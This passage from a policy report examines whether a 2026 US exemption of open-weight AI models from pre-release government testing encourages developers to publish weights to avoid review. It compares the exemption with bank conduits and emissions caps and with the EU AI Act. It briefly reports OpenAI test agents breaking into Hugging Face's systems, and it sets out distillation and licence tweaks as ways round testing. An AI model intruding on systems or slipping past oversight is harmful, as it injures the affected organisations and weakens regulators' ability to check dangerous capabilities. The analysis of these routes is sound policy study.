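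Meta's move from open to closed weights shows how strongly revenue affects that choice. Meta had built its reputation among developers on open weights, and many developers had projects that depended on Llama, but it still closed its best model once it wanted to charge for it. The move came before the exemption, so it can't show how developers respond to one.

Zuckerberg announced Meta's return to open weights on 10 August 2026. Meta published Muse Glimmer, a family of small models that run on a laptop, and promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market (Nolan, 2026, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*). Six days is too short to train a family of models, and Zuckerberg had already argued for open weights in a Wall Street Journal opinion piece in July. Meta may have guessed in July that officials would leave open models out, but the June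 order gave it no particular reason to.

In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, the essay that accompanied the announcement, Zuckerberg argued that a few companies should not control powerful AI and that the United States should lead in open models. He named limits on training data and on distillation as the obstacles for American open models. Testing was not among the stated reasons, and he never mentioned the exemption.

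Zuckerberg did object to government reviews that delay releases. He wrote that slowing American models "even by a month", the longest review the framework allows, could let foreign developers pull ahead. He proposed instead that companies give the government unfinished versions during training and lend it engineers, so that officials could prepare without delaying public access. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, contrasted his proposals with screening of up to a month. Meta therefore dislikes the kind of delay that open-weight developers escape, but Zuckerberg was discussing all American releases and did not give avoiding delay as a reason to publish weights.

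Meta also had commercial reasons. Nolan suggests that it wanted to regain momentum after recent models fell short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's, reassure investors, and give users and the government a reason to support it. *Meta to release new AI model’s weights* (Sunil, 2026) quotes Neil Shah of Counterpoint Research, who saw "an insatiable demand for non-Chinese open models". Any of these reasons could explain Meta's return to open weights without the exemption.

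### The release of Muse Spark Open

Meta published the promised weights on 15 October as Muse Spark Open. Chen (2026) reports in *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* that the model has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion at a time. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), two high-end Apple desktop computers can run it. Meta gave the model extra safety training because its weights would be public, and judged that the model met the thresholds of Meta's own risk framework. Meta mentioned no government test. It released detailed results with the weights but promised the full evaluation report for later, when it could no longer withdraw the model.

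The exemption probably saved Meta very little time. The company took 66 days from announcement to release, long enough for two 30-day reviews, although the final version may not have been ready for most of that period. The framework also may not have covered Meta's models anyway. Ramkumar's sources thought in August that they might not be powerful enough, even if Meta kept them closed. If so, T, the burden of taking the test, was zero for Muse Spark, and the exemption could not have changed the decision.

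Because it waited, Meta also gave up less of an advantage by publishing the model. In his essay, Zuckerberg calls even a two-month lead "incredibly valuable", and Meta published slightly more than two months after promising to. In 2024 he had argued that publishing a model gave away little advantage. Both statements can be true if a developer publishes only after most of its lead is gone.

### What the other developers did

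OpenAI released its gpt-oss models on 5 August 2025 (Hugging Face, *Welcome GPT OSS, the new open-source model family from OpenAI!*, 2025), almost exactly a year before officials described the exemption. The company said broad access to capable American open models would help expand "democratic AI rails". It had delayed the models for more safety testing, so testing affected the timing of an open release well before any government framework covered or exempted such releases.

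OpenAI has kept its strongest models closed. GPT-5.6, which it released in July 2026 after a government review, was the first American frontier model cleared this way, according to Stan (2026) in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval*. The main products OpenAI lists from late September to early November, including GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra, are closed too.

OpenAI's own safety rules may now prevent it from publishing the weights of a flagship model. On 1 September OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's rules require stronger safeguards at that level. Monitoring and account bans work only while the company controls access, so it is hard to see how OpenAI could publish such a model's weights and still follow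 its rules.

Google has been more consistent. It publishes the weights of its smaller Gemma models and sells access to Gemini. Qiu and colleagues treated this as evidence that stronger models cost more to give away.

The companies that supported open weights were generally those whose revenue did not depend on closed models. Nvidia earns its money from chips, so it can gain when other people run free models. It published Nemotron 3 Ultra in June 2026, two months before the exemption, and in July it joined 24 other companies in a letter supporting open weights. Tom's Hardware reported that the signatories included chipmakers, server makers, cloud companies and venture funds, that none of them sold access to a closed frontier model, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not signed.

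Thinking Machines, one of the newer American developers, published Inkling on 15 July after four outside organizations had tested it, so it doesn't appear to have chosen open weights to avoid testing. Smaller developers such as Arcee AI and Reflection have little reason to worry about a test that covers only state-of-the-art closed models, though the exemption could help them later. Nolan heard in August that the exemption might help companies trying to catch up with the leaders by leaving them fewer obstacles.

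DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.AI were publishing powerful models before the exemption, and Z.AI published GLM-5.3 soon after. A Bloomberg report summarized by Guancha, a Chinese news site, attributes the appeal of Chinese open models mainly to price, since they perform slightly worse than the best American ones. Chinese developers had little reason to take part in American tests, so avoiding those tests can't explain the releases.

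As of 1 September, the four highest-scoring models on Artificial Analysis's index were closed and the next four were open, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). This is roughly the pattern we would expect if revenue alone determined which models developers kept closed. But the evidence on Nvidia, Google and the smaller American developers comes mostly from releases before August, so it can't rule out that one of them has since changed its plans.

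### Why four months show so little

Developers had at most eight days to treat the exemption as settled, from the briefing on 4 August until 12 August, when WIRED reported the planned reversal. Insiders called a revision almost certain, according to 凤凰网. A company that needs months to train and prepare a model can't safely base its plans on a rule that may change before it releases the model.

A temporary exemption could still lead a developer to release a model early. If it expected officials to start testing open models in the winter, it might publish in the autumn, much as importers may have stockpiled goods before Europe's carbon charge began. Muse Spark Open came out during this period, but Meta had promised it two days before WIRED's report.

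Developers also didn't know exactly which models the framework covered. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) explains that this was still unclear in mid-October, when the government hadn't yet published the framework. A bank in 2004 could calculate to the dollar how much capital a conduit would save, but a small AI company excluded from the August meetings couldn't read the definition it might want to fall outside.

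The lending cases also took longer than four months. Banks cut back on risky loans to companies only after supervisors clarified their guidance, 20 months after issuing it. A study of the first four months would have found very little change.

Another problem is that there are few AI developers to study, whereas researchers studying California's carbon cap had 2,806 plants to compare. Suppose American companies release six frontier models in a year and each has a one-in-six chance of being open. On average, one will be. If two or more were open the following year, the exemption might appear to have at least doubled the number, but this would happen by chance about 26% of the time even if the exemption had no effect.

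More open releases would not necessarily mean that developers were evading the tests. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said the administration was "extremely interested in looking at ways to build US open source", according to Tech Brew. If developers respond to that encouragement, or to demand from customers who don't want Chinese models, they will publish more weights whether or not they want to avoid the tests.

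### Data that would reveal a shift

The most direct evidence would be a company's release plans from before and after 4 August. If the company planned in July to keep a model closed and in September to release it openly, and nothing else had changed, the exemption would be a plausible explanation. Emails about the costs of review would make it a strong one. Companies keep such records private, but Congress or a court could obtain them.

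Researchers without internal records could compare American developers with Chinese ones, which the framework doesn't reach in practice. If the exemption encourages open-weight releases, the share of near-frontier models with open weights should rise among American developers relative to Chinese ones. However, the United States restricted Chinese companies' access to advanced chips in November 2026, which could change Chinese releases over the same period and distort the comparison.

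Comparing American companies with one another might work better. The switching condition predicts that a chip company with a frontier model will respond to the exemption more than a company that relies on subscription revenue, and that companies whose models are too weak for the framework to cover will respond little. If all three groups increased their open-weight releases by similar amounts, demand or politics would be a more likely cause than testing.

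For each model, researchers would need to know when it was first released in closed form, when it was openly released, if ever, the terms of its licence, and whether the developer submitted it to the government. The gap between the two release dates may be the most revealing, because a developer that wants to avoid a pre-release test has to publish the weights at launch, while one that is merely giving away old models will publish them much later.

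Ending the exemption would offer another test. If officials began reviewing open models and some developers then closed theirs or released weaker ones, that would suggest the exemption had mattered. The government could make all this easier to study by publishing the date any change took effect and a list of the models it had reviewed.

### How AI differs from lending and emissions

The table compares publishing a model's weights with three of the ways in which lenders and producers moved activity outside a rule.

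| Feature | Bank conduits before 2007 | Loans made by nonbanks | Production outside an emissions cap | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the exempt form a good substitute? | Almost perfect | Good where nonbanks can fund or sell the loans | Perfect for electricity, worse for heavy goods | Good for users, poor for a developer that sells access |
| What does switching cost? | Very little | The bank loses the business | Little if the firm has spare plant elsewhere | Much of the model's revenue |
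| How binding is the rule? | Binding | Capital rules binding, 2013 guidance advisory | Binding but often cheap | Voluntary, with informal pressure |
| Can the firm reverse the step? | Yes | Yes, with later loans | Yes, unless it has closed the plant | No |
| Who bears the harm? | Mostly the bank | Mostly the nonbank's investors | People everywhere | Mostly people outside the company |

Revenue is the largest difference. A bank that moved mortgage securities into a conduit kept the profit from them, and a company that shifts production from California to Texas still sells what it makes. But a developer that publishes a model's weights lets other companies sell access to it. On the day Meta published Muse Spark Open, seven other companies were already offering it to customers.

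For this reason, the cost of obeying the rule does not reliably predict how many developers will avoid it. California's carbon cap cost the affected firms about $12 a ton, and production still moved because firms with underused plants could move it cheaply. A $150 million test would cost OpenAI a far larger sum, but a trivial one compared with the revenue from a flagship model.

In mortgages and leveraged lending, banks instead lost business to companies outside the rules. The AI equivalent would be customers leaving tested closed models for untested open ones. Some may well be switching, but probably because open models are cheaper and customers can run them on their own computers, not because of the tests.

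The closest legal parallel is the leveraged lending guidance, which was also non-binding. If AI follows the same pattern, few developers will switch to open releases while the framework stays vague, and more will switch if officials spell out what they expect. Clearer rules would bring more closed models into testing, but they would also make it easier for a developer to calculate what an open release would save.

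Publishing weights is irreversible, which should make developers more cautious. A bank could close a conduit, but Meta can't take back Muse Spark Open. A company that published weights to escape the test might also find that officials had changed the rule a month later, leaving it with neither the revenue nor the exemption. But any arbitrage that did occur would outlast the rule that caused it, because published weights stay in circulation, whereas loans made under an old lending rule eventually fall due.

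AI is more like pollution than like the conduits because most of the harm falls on people other than the developer. Banks stood to take most of the conduits' losses, which gave them some reason to be careful, although not enough. If a criminal uses an open-weight model to attack a hospital, the hospital and its patients bear most of the harm. Much the same is true of a closed model, but its developer can trace and ban the attacker, and the government can order the developer to act. A developer that publishes the weights gives up that control and much of the responsibility that comes with it.

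### A closed flagship and an open sibling

A developer can avoid most of the lost revenue by publishing the weights of a model other than its best current one, as Meta, OpenAI and Google have all done. The open model can be an older flagship, a smaller model, or one trained on a flagship's outputs, as Meta did when it trained Muse Glimmer on the outputs of Muse Spark. The company keeps its subscriptions and gains the goodwill of outside developers.

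This makes the mixed strategy the most likely route for arbitrage, but not every open sibling is a case of arbitrage. A developer loses less profit by publishing an older flagship. Suppose publishing a new model would lose a developer $3 billion in future profit, and that this loss halves every two months as rivals catch up. After about nine months, the loss would be below $150 million, the cost of the test in the earlier example. But if the framework covered the model, the government had a chance to test it before the closed launch nine months earlier. The exemption would then spare the developer only a second test, of what people could do with the weights. Given the lags that researchers measured in 2026, another developer would probably have published an equally capable model by then, so the release would add less danger.

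A new small model has never had a government test. But if the framework covers only state-of-the-art models, a small model usually falls outside it whether it is open or closed, so its developer doesn't avoid any testing by publishing the weights. Any danger the model poses then goes untested because of the framework's limited coverage rather than the open-weight exemption.

The threshold could change that. If officials fix it at the level of Mythos-class models and GPT-5.6, for both closed and open models, cheaper and smaller models will reach it as the technology improves. A developer could then have a covered model that earns little, and an exemption for open weights would be worth using. This will seldom happen if the threshold rises with the best models.

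In that case, distillation would be the route to watch. A developer could submit its flagship, fix what the testers found, and then train a smaller open model on the flagship's outputs. The smaller model would learn some of the flagship's skills, perhaps including dangerous ones, but the fixes might not carry over, especially if they were classifiers or account bans. The smaller model might also benefit from the flagship's reputation as a tested model. No public evidence shows that a developer has done this to avoid review. Meta distilled Muse Glimmer, but from a model that may not have been covered.

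Developers can also use licences to keep revenue. Meta published Muse Spark Open under "limited commercial terms, which allow many developers to use the model for free", and others presumably have to negotiate. Moonshot used a custom licence for Kimi K3. A developer can also sell hosted access to a model whose weights it has published, and many customers will pay for that rather than buy servers. Each of these options lowers G, which makes the exemption more attractive.

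It is not clear how restrictive a licence can become before a model stops counting as open. According to press accounts, the framework covers "closed-source" models and excludes "open" ones, terms that can be read strictly or loosely. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the training-data information required by the Open Source Initiative's definition, so a strict reading of "open source" would exempt almost nothing. Under a loose reading, a company could avoid the test by publishing its weights, even if only hobbyists could use them for free and every business had to pay.

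The nearest precedent is Chrysler's PT Cruiser, a small car that counted as a light truck. An AI developer seeking a similar advantage would adjust the model's licence, size or release date.

### How much the comparison can predict

The analogy is plausible because the incentives are similar. Lenders and producers switched to the exempt form when it was cheap to adopt and officials put real pressure on the regulated one, and nothing about AI suggests that its developers care less about costs. The absence of any public statement about testing is also only weak evidence that developers aren't using the exemption to avoid it. Banks did not advertise their conduits as a way to hold less capital, and economists inferred that purpose from the kind of guarantee the banks chose.

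However, the banks and power companies were choosing between two ways to make nearly the same profit, while an AI developer deciding whether to publish weights is choosing between two different businesses. The decision affects its revenue, its relations with outside developers, its rivals and its political position, and for most companies a month's delay for testing is a small part of it. Meta changed its mind about publishing weights twice in about two years, and money and competition explain both changes better than testing does.

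The objection is convincing for OpenAI and Anthropic, which depend on selling access to their best models. It is much weaker for a company like Nvidia, which earns its money elsewhere. Nvidia had no model near the frontier in August, so it had nothing to gain from the exemption. If it builds one that can compete with the leading closed models, it will have strong reasons to publish the weights anyway, because free models help sell chips. The exemption would matter if Nvidia were undecided between selling access and publishing, or if a chip customer objected to a free competitor. Even then, outsiders would struggle to tell whether Nvidia had published the weights to avoid the test.

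## What would be lost by testing open-weight models?

Little would probably be lost if the tests lasted no more than a month, covered only models near the frontier and gave officials no power to block a release. People who defend the exemption usually point to the benefits of open-weight models, most of which would survive a month's delay. Two concerns are harder to dismiss: someone defending a network may need a new model during that month, and officials who dislike a test result may press the developer not to release the model.

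### Official support for open models

The Trump administration supported open models for a year before it exempted them. Its July 2025 AI Action Plan, available as AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), says startups can build on open models without depending on a closed provider, and businesses and agencies can use them with data too sensitive to send to a vendor. Academic researchers often need the weights for rigorous experiments. The plan adds that American open models could become global standards, which gives them "geostrategic value".

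The plan leaves the choice between open and closed release "fundamentally up to the developer" and recommends that the government create a supportive environment for open models. Its recommendations include cheaper computing power for startups and academics, and help for small businesses to adopt open models. None of these recommendations would exempt open models from tests, and the plan also calls for more government work on evaluating AI.

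On 4 August 2026, the day officials described the exemption to companies, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said he wanted American open-source AI to become "the preferential adoption by planet Earth", according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). He also said that a regulatory regime would be obsolete within 48 hours, which is an objection to regulating any AI, open or closed. A voluntary test of open models could be part of the "flexible, adaptable structure" he preferred for exchanging information with companies.

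Official support had limits. In mid-July, a senior White House official left open the possibility of further executive action on open-source models because of concerns about China, according to Semafor's *White House not ruling out action on open-source AI models* (2026).

### The industry letter of July 2026

The best-known defence of open weights, the open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), responded to a possible ban on Chinese models rather than to testing. After Moonshot released Kimi K3, reports suggested that the administration might ban Chinese models. A White House official called the reports "baseless speculation", according to The Next Web's *A Chinese model split Silicon Valley. Now the startups are fighting back*. Twenty-five companies and organizations published the letter on 24 July. Microsoft organized it, according to Willison (2026), in *Open letters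 about AI development*, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang promoted it in his first post on X.

The letter argues that open weights give more people access to AI, increase competition, let customers control their own data and models, and help defenders find and fix weaknesses. It concedes that they carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control of the weights and modified versions are hard to trace. It asks policymakers to fund computing power and shared evaluation tools, to leave distillation legal, and to avoid "premature restrictions on open models".

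The letter never mentions government tests before release. It says the right response to the risks "is not to prohibit open weights", and it praises openness partly because it allows "rigorous benchmarking and evaluation". A company could sign the letter and still support testing. Restricting Chinese models was also a separate question from the testing framework. Joseph Hoefer of Monument Advocacy described the dispute over those models to Axios as "an access and procurement fight".

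The first signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Dell and Palantir, along with open-source groups such as Mozilla and the Linux Foundation. Smaller model developers such as Arcee AI, Reflection and France's Mistral also signed, as did the venture firms Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator. 虎嗅网 points out that the two venture firms had led the founding of another signatory, the lobby group American Innovators Network.

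OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not sign the letter from Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta on its first day. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, described them as the companies with the most to gain from a crackdown. OpenAI signed within a day, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta*, and Google joined over the same weekend. By 3 August more than 270 organizations had signed, including Amazon and SpaceX, according to Microsoft's copy of the letter, but Anthropic had not.

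Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) notes that a company's source of income helps predict its position on open-weight models. Nvidia gains from every additional model that needs chips. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and cheap open models could reduce their profit margins. OpenAI's decision to sign the letter doesn't fit this pattern well, but the letter didn't commit the company to anything. Fortune (2026) reported that in an interview the day before the letter, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, repeated that the company believed in "access" but did not directly oppose a ban.

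Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a company statement on 27 July. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and that banning American businesses from using them would do little about misuse, since criminals are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Such a rule could slow competitors that publish their weights, so Anthropic has a commercial interest too, although its own models would face the same tests.

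### The burden on small developers and universities

Burak Oktenli argued in the Washington Examiner that mandatory testing would put small American developers and research groups at a disadvantage because only the biggest companies could afford months of lawyers and compliance work. He gave no cost figures. The August framework allows the government up to 30 days with a model, though preparing for a test could take a developer longer.

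The government hasn't published the cost of an evaluation, but CAISI's budget allows a rough estimate. CAISI completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, about 21 months after it signed its first agreements. If its budget was $10 million a year throughout and it spent all of that on evaluations, each one cost the government less than about $440,000. The developer also has to provide staff to support the testers, and it loses income or momentum while it waits. A large company would hardly notice the staff costs, but the wait could be a serious problem for a startup with one model and a few months' money.

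The argument is weaker for frontier models because few small developers make them. There doesn't seem to be a published count, but none of the three companies the framework appeared to cover in August is small. The American companies most likely to publish weights near the frontier are also large. Meta and Nvidia already publish weights, and SpaceX's AI business plans to publish the weights of its Grok models, according to Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*.

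University researchers mostly work with much smaller models. The models in *Deep Ignorance*, for example, had less than 1% as many weights as Muse Spark Open. A capability threshold would exempt such models from testing. Amodei accepts this, and cites recent industry proposals that would test the most capable models, open or closed, but entirely exempt less capable ones, such as those from startups and academia.

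Universities and startups would face a much heavier burden if every modified model needed its own test. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission on China, counts more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face. CAISI could never examine that many, so any workable rule would have to test the original release and exempt most derivatives.

The burden argument therefore supports exempting models below the frontier and ordinary modifications of any model. It doesn't support exempting a frontier model made by Meta or Nvidia. A small company that reached the frontier could fairly complain about the cost, but its model could be just as dangerous as a large company's.

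### Delay and Chinese competition

Oktenli also argued that China would gain from any policy that made American open models slower, more expensive or less predictable to release. American testers can't make Chinese developers wait, so only American releases would be delayed. Amodei, who supports testing, concedes part of this point. He wrote that tests would have to be global to be effective, and that even the Chinese Communist Party would need to take part.

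American companies certainly use Chinese models, but the most quoted figure is doubtful. Senator Tom Cotton cited Luong's paper when he wrote to the Commerce Secretary that nearly 80% of US startups build applications on Chinese models (Cotton, 2026). VC Cafe's *Why Open Source AI From China Is Eating Silicon Valley's Lunch* repeats a similar figure from Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, about startups that pitch to his firm. If Cotton's figure came from Casado's remark, it describes the companies one investor meets, not American startups in general.

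Chinese and American models are closer in download counts. A study by MIT and Hugging Face found that Chinese models made up 17% of downloads of new open models over a year and American models 15.8%, according to the same VC Cafe post. These figures don't measure use in the United States, and a download may never lead to a product.

Individual cases are better evidence of why companies choose Chinese models. Cotton cites Airbnb, whose chatbot uses Qwen, and the coding company Cursor. The investor Tunguz reported in March 2026 that Cursor had built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, which was eight weeks old, while the American alternative, gpt-oss, was about eight months old. Composer 2 performed nearly as well as the best models at an eighth of the price.

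Tunguz calculated that leading American open models were eight months old on average, while Chinese ones were seven weeks old. This gap of more than six months arose when no government framework required testing of American open models. American companies were releasing strong open models too rarely. A 30-day test would delay each release but would not make releases less frequent unless it discouraged developers from releasing at all.

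Some investors blame fear of regulation for that scarcity. Andreessen Horowitz's *From Code Search to AI Agents* (2026) says that regulatory fear "killed American open-source development". The firm invests in AI companies and had an interest in lighter rules. At least for Meta, once the leading American publisher of weights, there is a simpler explanation. It closed its best model mainly to sell access.

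The effect of a month's delay depends on how far ahead the model is. If an American company were about to publish a model as good as the best closed ones, and Chinese open models were 4 to 7 months behind, as the UK institute found in hacking, the company would still lead by 3 to 6 months after the test. If the American model were only level with the latest Chinese release, the company could lose customers during the month. Luong describes a feedback loop in which wide adoption leads to improvements, which lead to more adoption, so some of those customers might not come back.

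But a model that is only level with its Chinese rivals would usually be below the frontier, so a test of frontier models wouldn't cover it. Releasing it would also add little danger while an equivalent Chinese model was available. The models that delay would hurt most are therefore mostly the ones that least need testing.

The government can also help American open models without exempting them from testing. Cotton, who wants an American open ecosystem to rival China's, proposed barring federal contractors from using Chinese models. He said this would send "an unmistakable demand signal" for American alternatives. A favourable test result might also help American models, since he warned that Chinese models could contain hidden backdoors and that audits offer limited assurance.

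Nearly 200 startups wrote to the administration in July, through the new Little Tech Association, to defend their access to Chinese models. One founder told reporters that a ban on those models would make hundreds of companies "instantly die". Testing American open models would not affect that access. Competition with China is a good reason to keep tests short and exempt models below the frontier, but it does little to justify exempting a model that is clearly ahead of every open rival.

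### Open models in cyber defence

The best evidence that open weights help defenders comes from an intrusion at Hugging Face in July. After OpenAI's test agents broke into the company's systems, its security team wanted to use AI to analyse what the agents had done. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the team first tried closed models through their developers' services. The safeguards on those models couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker, so they blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands.

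Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers. The team used it to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events and reconstruct the attack in hours, which would usually have taken days. None of the attacker's data, or the stolen credentials in it, left the company's systems.

The episode has become central to the industry's case. Nvidia cited it when it launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of companies that wants policymakers to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities". Nvidia wrote that Hugging Face used the model to "contain the intrusion", a slightly stronger claim than Hugging Face's own, which was that it used the model for forensic analysis. Hugging Face added that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

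The company's estimate of the time it saved is a single self-reported figure from an unusually skilled team. Futurum Group's *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Bets Open Models Beat Closed Ones* points out that most corporate security teams lack the hardware and expertise to run such a model, and that attackers can use the same model without refusals. Developers of closed models can also loosen restrictions for trusted defenders. OpenAI later added Hugging Face to its programme for this purpose, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. However, a defender that isn't enrolled when an attack begins may have to wait.

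Even so, a delay could have mattered. Z.AI published GLM-5.2 on 16 June, and the OpenAI models carried out their attack between 9 and 13 July, according to Mitchell. If a 30-day test had postponed the release until 16 July, Hugging Face couldn't have used GLM-5.2 during the attack. It could have tried an older open model, such as DeepSeek V4 Pro, but nobody knows how well that would have worked. An American test wouldn't have delayed a Chinese model, but it could delay an American model that defenders need during a similar attack.

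Officials could reduce this loss by giving defenders the model during the review. The June order already provides for early access by trusted partners, and Cairncross said the administration wanted defenders to have the technology "as quickly and at scale as possible", according to CyberScoop (2026). Early access would be harder to arrange for an open-weight model than for a closed one, because any partner that received the weights could leak them.

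The industry letter makes the broader claim that openness improves security because many people can examine a model. It compares open weights with open-source software, but 虎嗅网 objects that nobody can read billions of numbers the way a programmer reads source code. Outsiders can still run experiments on open-weight models that they can't run on closed ones, and repeat each other's experiments. Much of the research on removing safeguards depends on this access, and that research could all go ahead after a pre-release test.

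Amodei disputes the letter's assumption that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, for example, he fears a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years even in the best case. The Hugging Face incident involved hacking, so it isn't evidence against his claim about biology. If open weights favour defenders in one field and attackers in another, officials need to know what each model can do in both.

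The security argument therefore supports publishing weights, but not exempting any group of models from tests. It is also a good reason to finish those tests quickly.

### Dependence on a few closed companies

Customers of a closed model depend on its developer, which in turn depends on the government's tolerance. When Anthropic suspended its two best models in June, a company running an open-weight model on its own servers could have kept using it. The industry letter warns that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure". Oktenli adds that federal agencies can adapt an open model without depending on one vendor's policies or finances.

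Competition also affects prices, and the law firm Mishcon de Reya warns that restricting open models may favour large AI companies, though it considers Anthropic's cybersecurity concerns credible. It recommends regulating by capability, risk and enforceable controls rather than by openness alone.

A month-long test would do little to restore the closed companies' power, because the open model would still be released and the closed companies' frontier models would be delayed just as long. Under the exemption, only closed models are delayed, so the government gives open ones a small competitive advantage. That could be a sensible policy if officials think the closed companies are too powerful, but subsidizing computing power would help open developers without leaving their most capable models untested.

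Most of the competition the letter describes also takes place below the frontier. It recommends "reserving frontier-scale capability for genuine frontier problems" and using cheaper, specialized models for everything else. Those cheaper models would fall outside a test with a high capability threshold. The few open models above the threshold matter more for limiting concentration, because an open alternative would stop two or three companies from controlling the most powerful systems.

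Open weights wouldn't remove every kind of dependence. Anyone who runs a large model still needs chips or cloud computing, and the companies that sell them were prominent among the letter's signatories.

Concern about market concentration is a reason to exempt open-weight models below the frontier, where most customers would use them. At the frontier, it would justify an exemption only if testing stopped developers from publishing their models, or made publication so uncertain that they gave up. That could happen if developers came to need permission from what began as a voluntary review.

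### Licensing and free speech

Oktenli warned against turning Washington into "the national software-release office". Officials reply that the June order rules this out, and a summary from the House Republican Policy Committee (2026) repeats the claim. But an administration can amend its own order, and this one restricted Anthropic's models ten days after signing it. Some people also want a stricter system, including Amodei, who has called for mandatory tests.

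This worry also applies to closed models, which the administration tests anyway. It is more serious for open-weight models because nobody can recall the weights after release. Officials can accept a limited release of a closed model after an alarming test, but they have a stronger reason to press the developer of an open model for an indefinite delay.

US free-speech law would limit how far testing requirements could go. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, rules that require official permission to publish. In Bernstein v. Department of Justice, a federal appeals court ruled in 1999 that encryption source code was speech, and that the government couldn't require its author to get an export licence before publishing it. The court withdrew that opinion when it agreed to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before a new decision. In 2000, another appeals court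 held in Junger v. Daley that the First Amendment protects source code.

Other decisions are more favorable to the government. In Universal City Studios v. Corley, an appeals court in 2001 accepted that computer code was speech but upheld an order against publishing a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did. A government trying to stop the release of a dangerous model would probably make the same argument. The case for treating weights as speech may also be weaker than it is for source code, since training produces weights automatically and people can't read them to learn an author's ideas.

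A truly voluntary test raises little difficulty, because a developer that declines can still publish its weights. Informal government pressure can be unlawful, though. In 1963, the Supreme Court ruled in Bantam Books v. Sullivan against a Rhode Island commission that sent book distributors lists of objectionable books. The commission couldn't ban books, but the distributors reasonably took its notices as threats. If officials privately warned a developer not to publish its weights, the developer could make a similar complaint, but only if it was willing to sue a government that might also be its customer.

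The free-speech argument supports protecting all open-weight models, including the most capable, from a rule that requires permission to publish, but not exempting them from a request for early access that the developer can safely refuse. While the framework is secret, it is unclear whether developers can safely refuse, and this is the best reason defenders of the exemption have for caution about extending the framework to open-weight models.

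## What rules could replace a blanket exemption?

The simplest replacement is a threshold that applies to open and closed models alike. The European Union, California and New York have passed such laws, though their thresholds are based on the computing power used in training rather than on what a model can do. None of these laws makes every developer wait for a government test. A shared threshold would remove the incentive to publish weights in order to avoid testing. Chinese models would need other measures, and an American open model a year behind the frontier might still go untested.

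### Open-source models in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act sets duties for developers of "general-purpose" models, which can do many kinds of tasks. Article 53 requires them to keep technical documentation for officials, give documentation to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Article 54 requires developers outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it. Articles 53(2) and 54(6) exempt developers of open-source models from both documentation requirements and from appointing a representative, but they must still adopt a copyright policy and publish the summary.

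This relief ends when a model poses "systemic risk". Article 51 presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the European Commission can designate other models. Developers of these models have the full set of duties "regardless of whether the model is open-source", according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. They must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, which can happen before training ends. Article 55 then requires them to evaluate the model, attack it to find weaknesses, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft, though this last duty means little once anyone can download the weights.

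European lawmakers reasoned that an open release already provides much of the information that the documentation duties are meant to secure. The American exemption differs because it removes a pre-release test, which publishing the weights does not replace.

The European Commission also defines open source more narrowly than most people do. Under its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which are not legally binding, a model qualifies for relief only if its licence lets anyone obtain, use, change and redistribute it for free. A research-only licence doesn't qualify, nor does one that requires large companies or commercial users to pay. The developer may still sell optional support, verify who is downloading the model, and forbid uses that seriously threaten public safety. Meta's "limited commercial terms" for Muse Spark Open would therefore probably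 not qualify. A loose reading of the American framework, by contrast, might exempt a developer that publishes weights and charges businesses to use them.

The compute threshold is easier to get around. If a developer distils a small model from a flagship, the European Commission doesn't count the computation that trained the flagship. Suppose the flagship took 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train and the small model took 4 × 10²⁴, including those used to generate its training data. The small model falls below the threshold even if it has learned some of the flagship's dangerous skills, unless the Commission designates it. Estimates may also be off by 30%, so a developer that reports 0.9 × 10²⁵ operations in good faith could have used 1.17 × 10²⁵.

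A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model is no longer among the most advanced, a standard the Commission treats as rising over time. The Commission won't accept the argument that safeguards make the model safe. This is sensible for open-weight models, because users can remove the safeguards.

People who modify a model take on its developer's duties only if they use more than about a third of the original training computation. This spares almost everyone who fine-tunes a model for ordinary purposes, but also anyone who strips out the safeguards.

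### European enforcement by late 2026

The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

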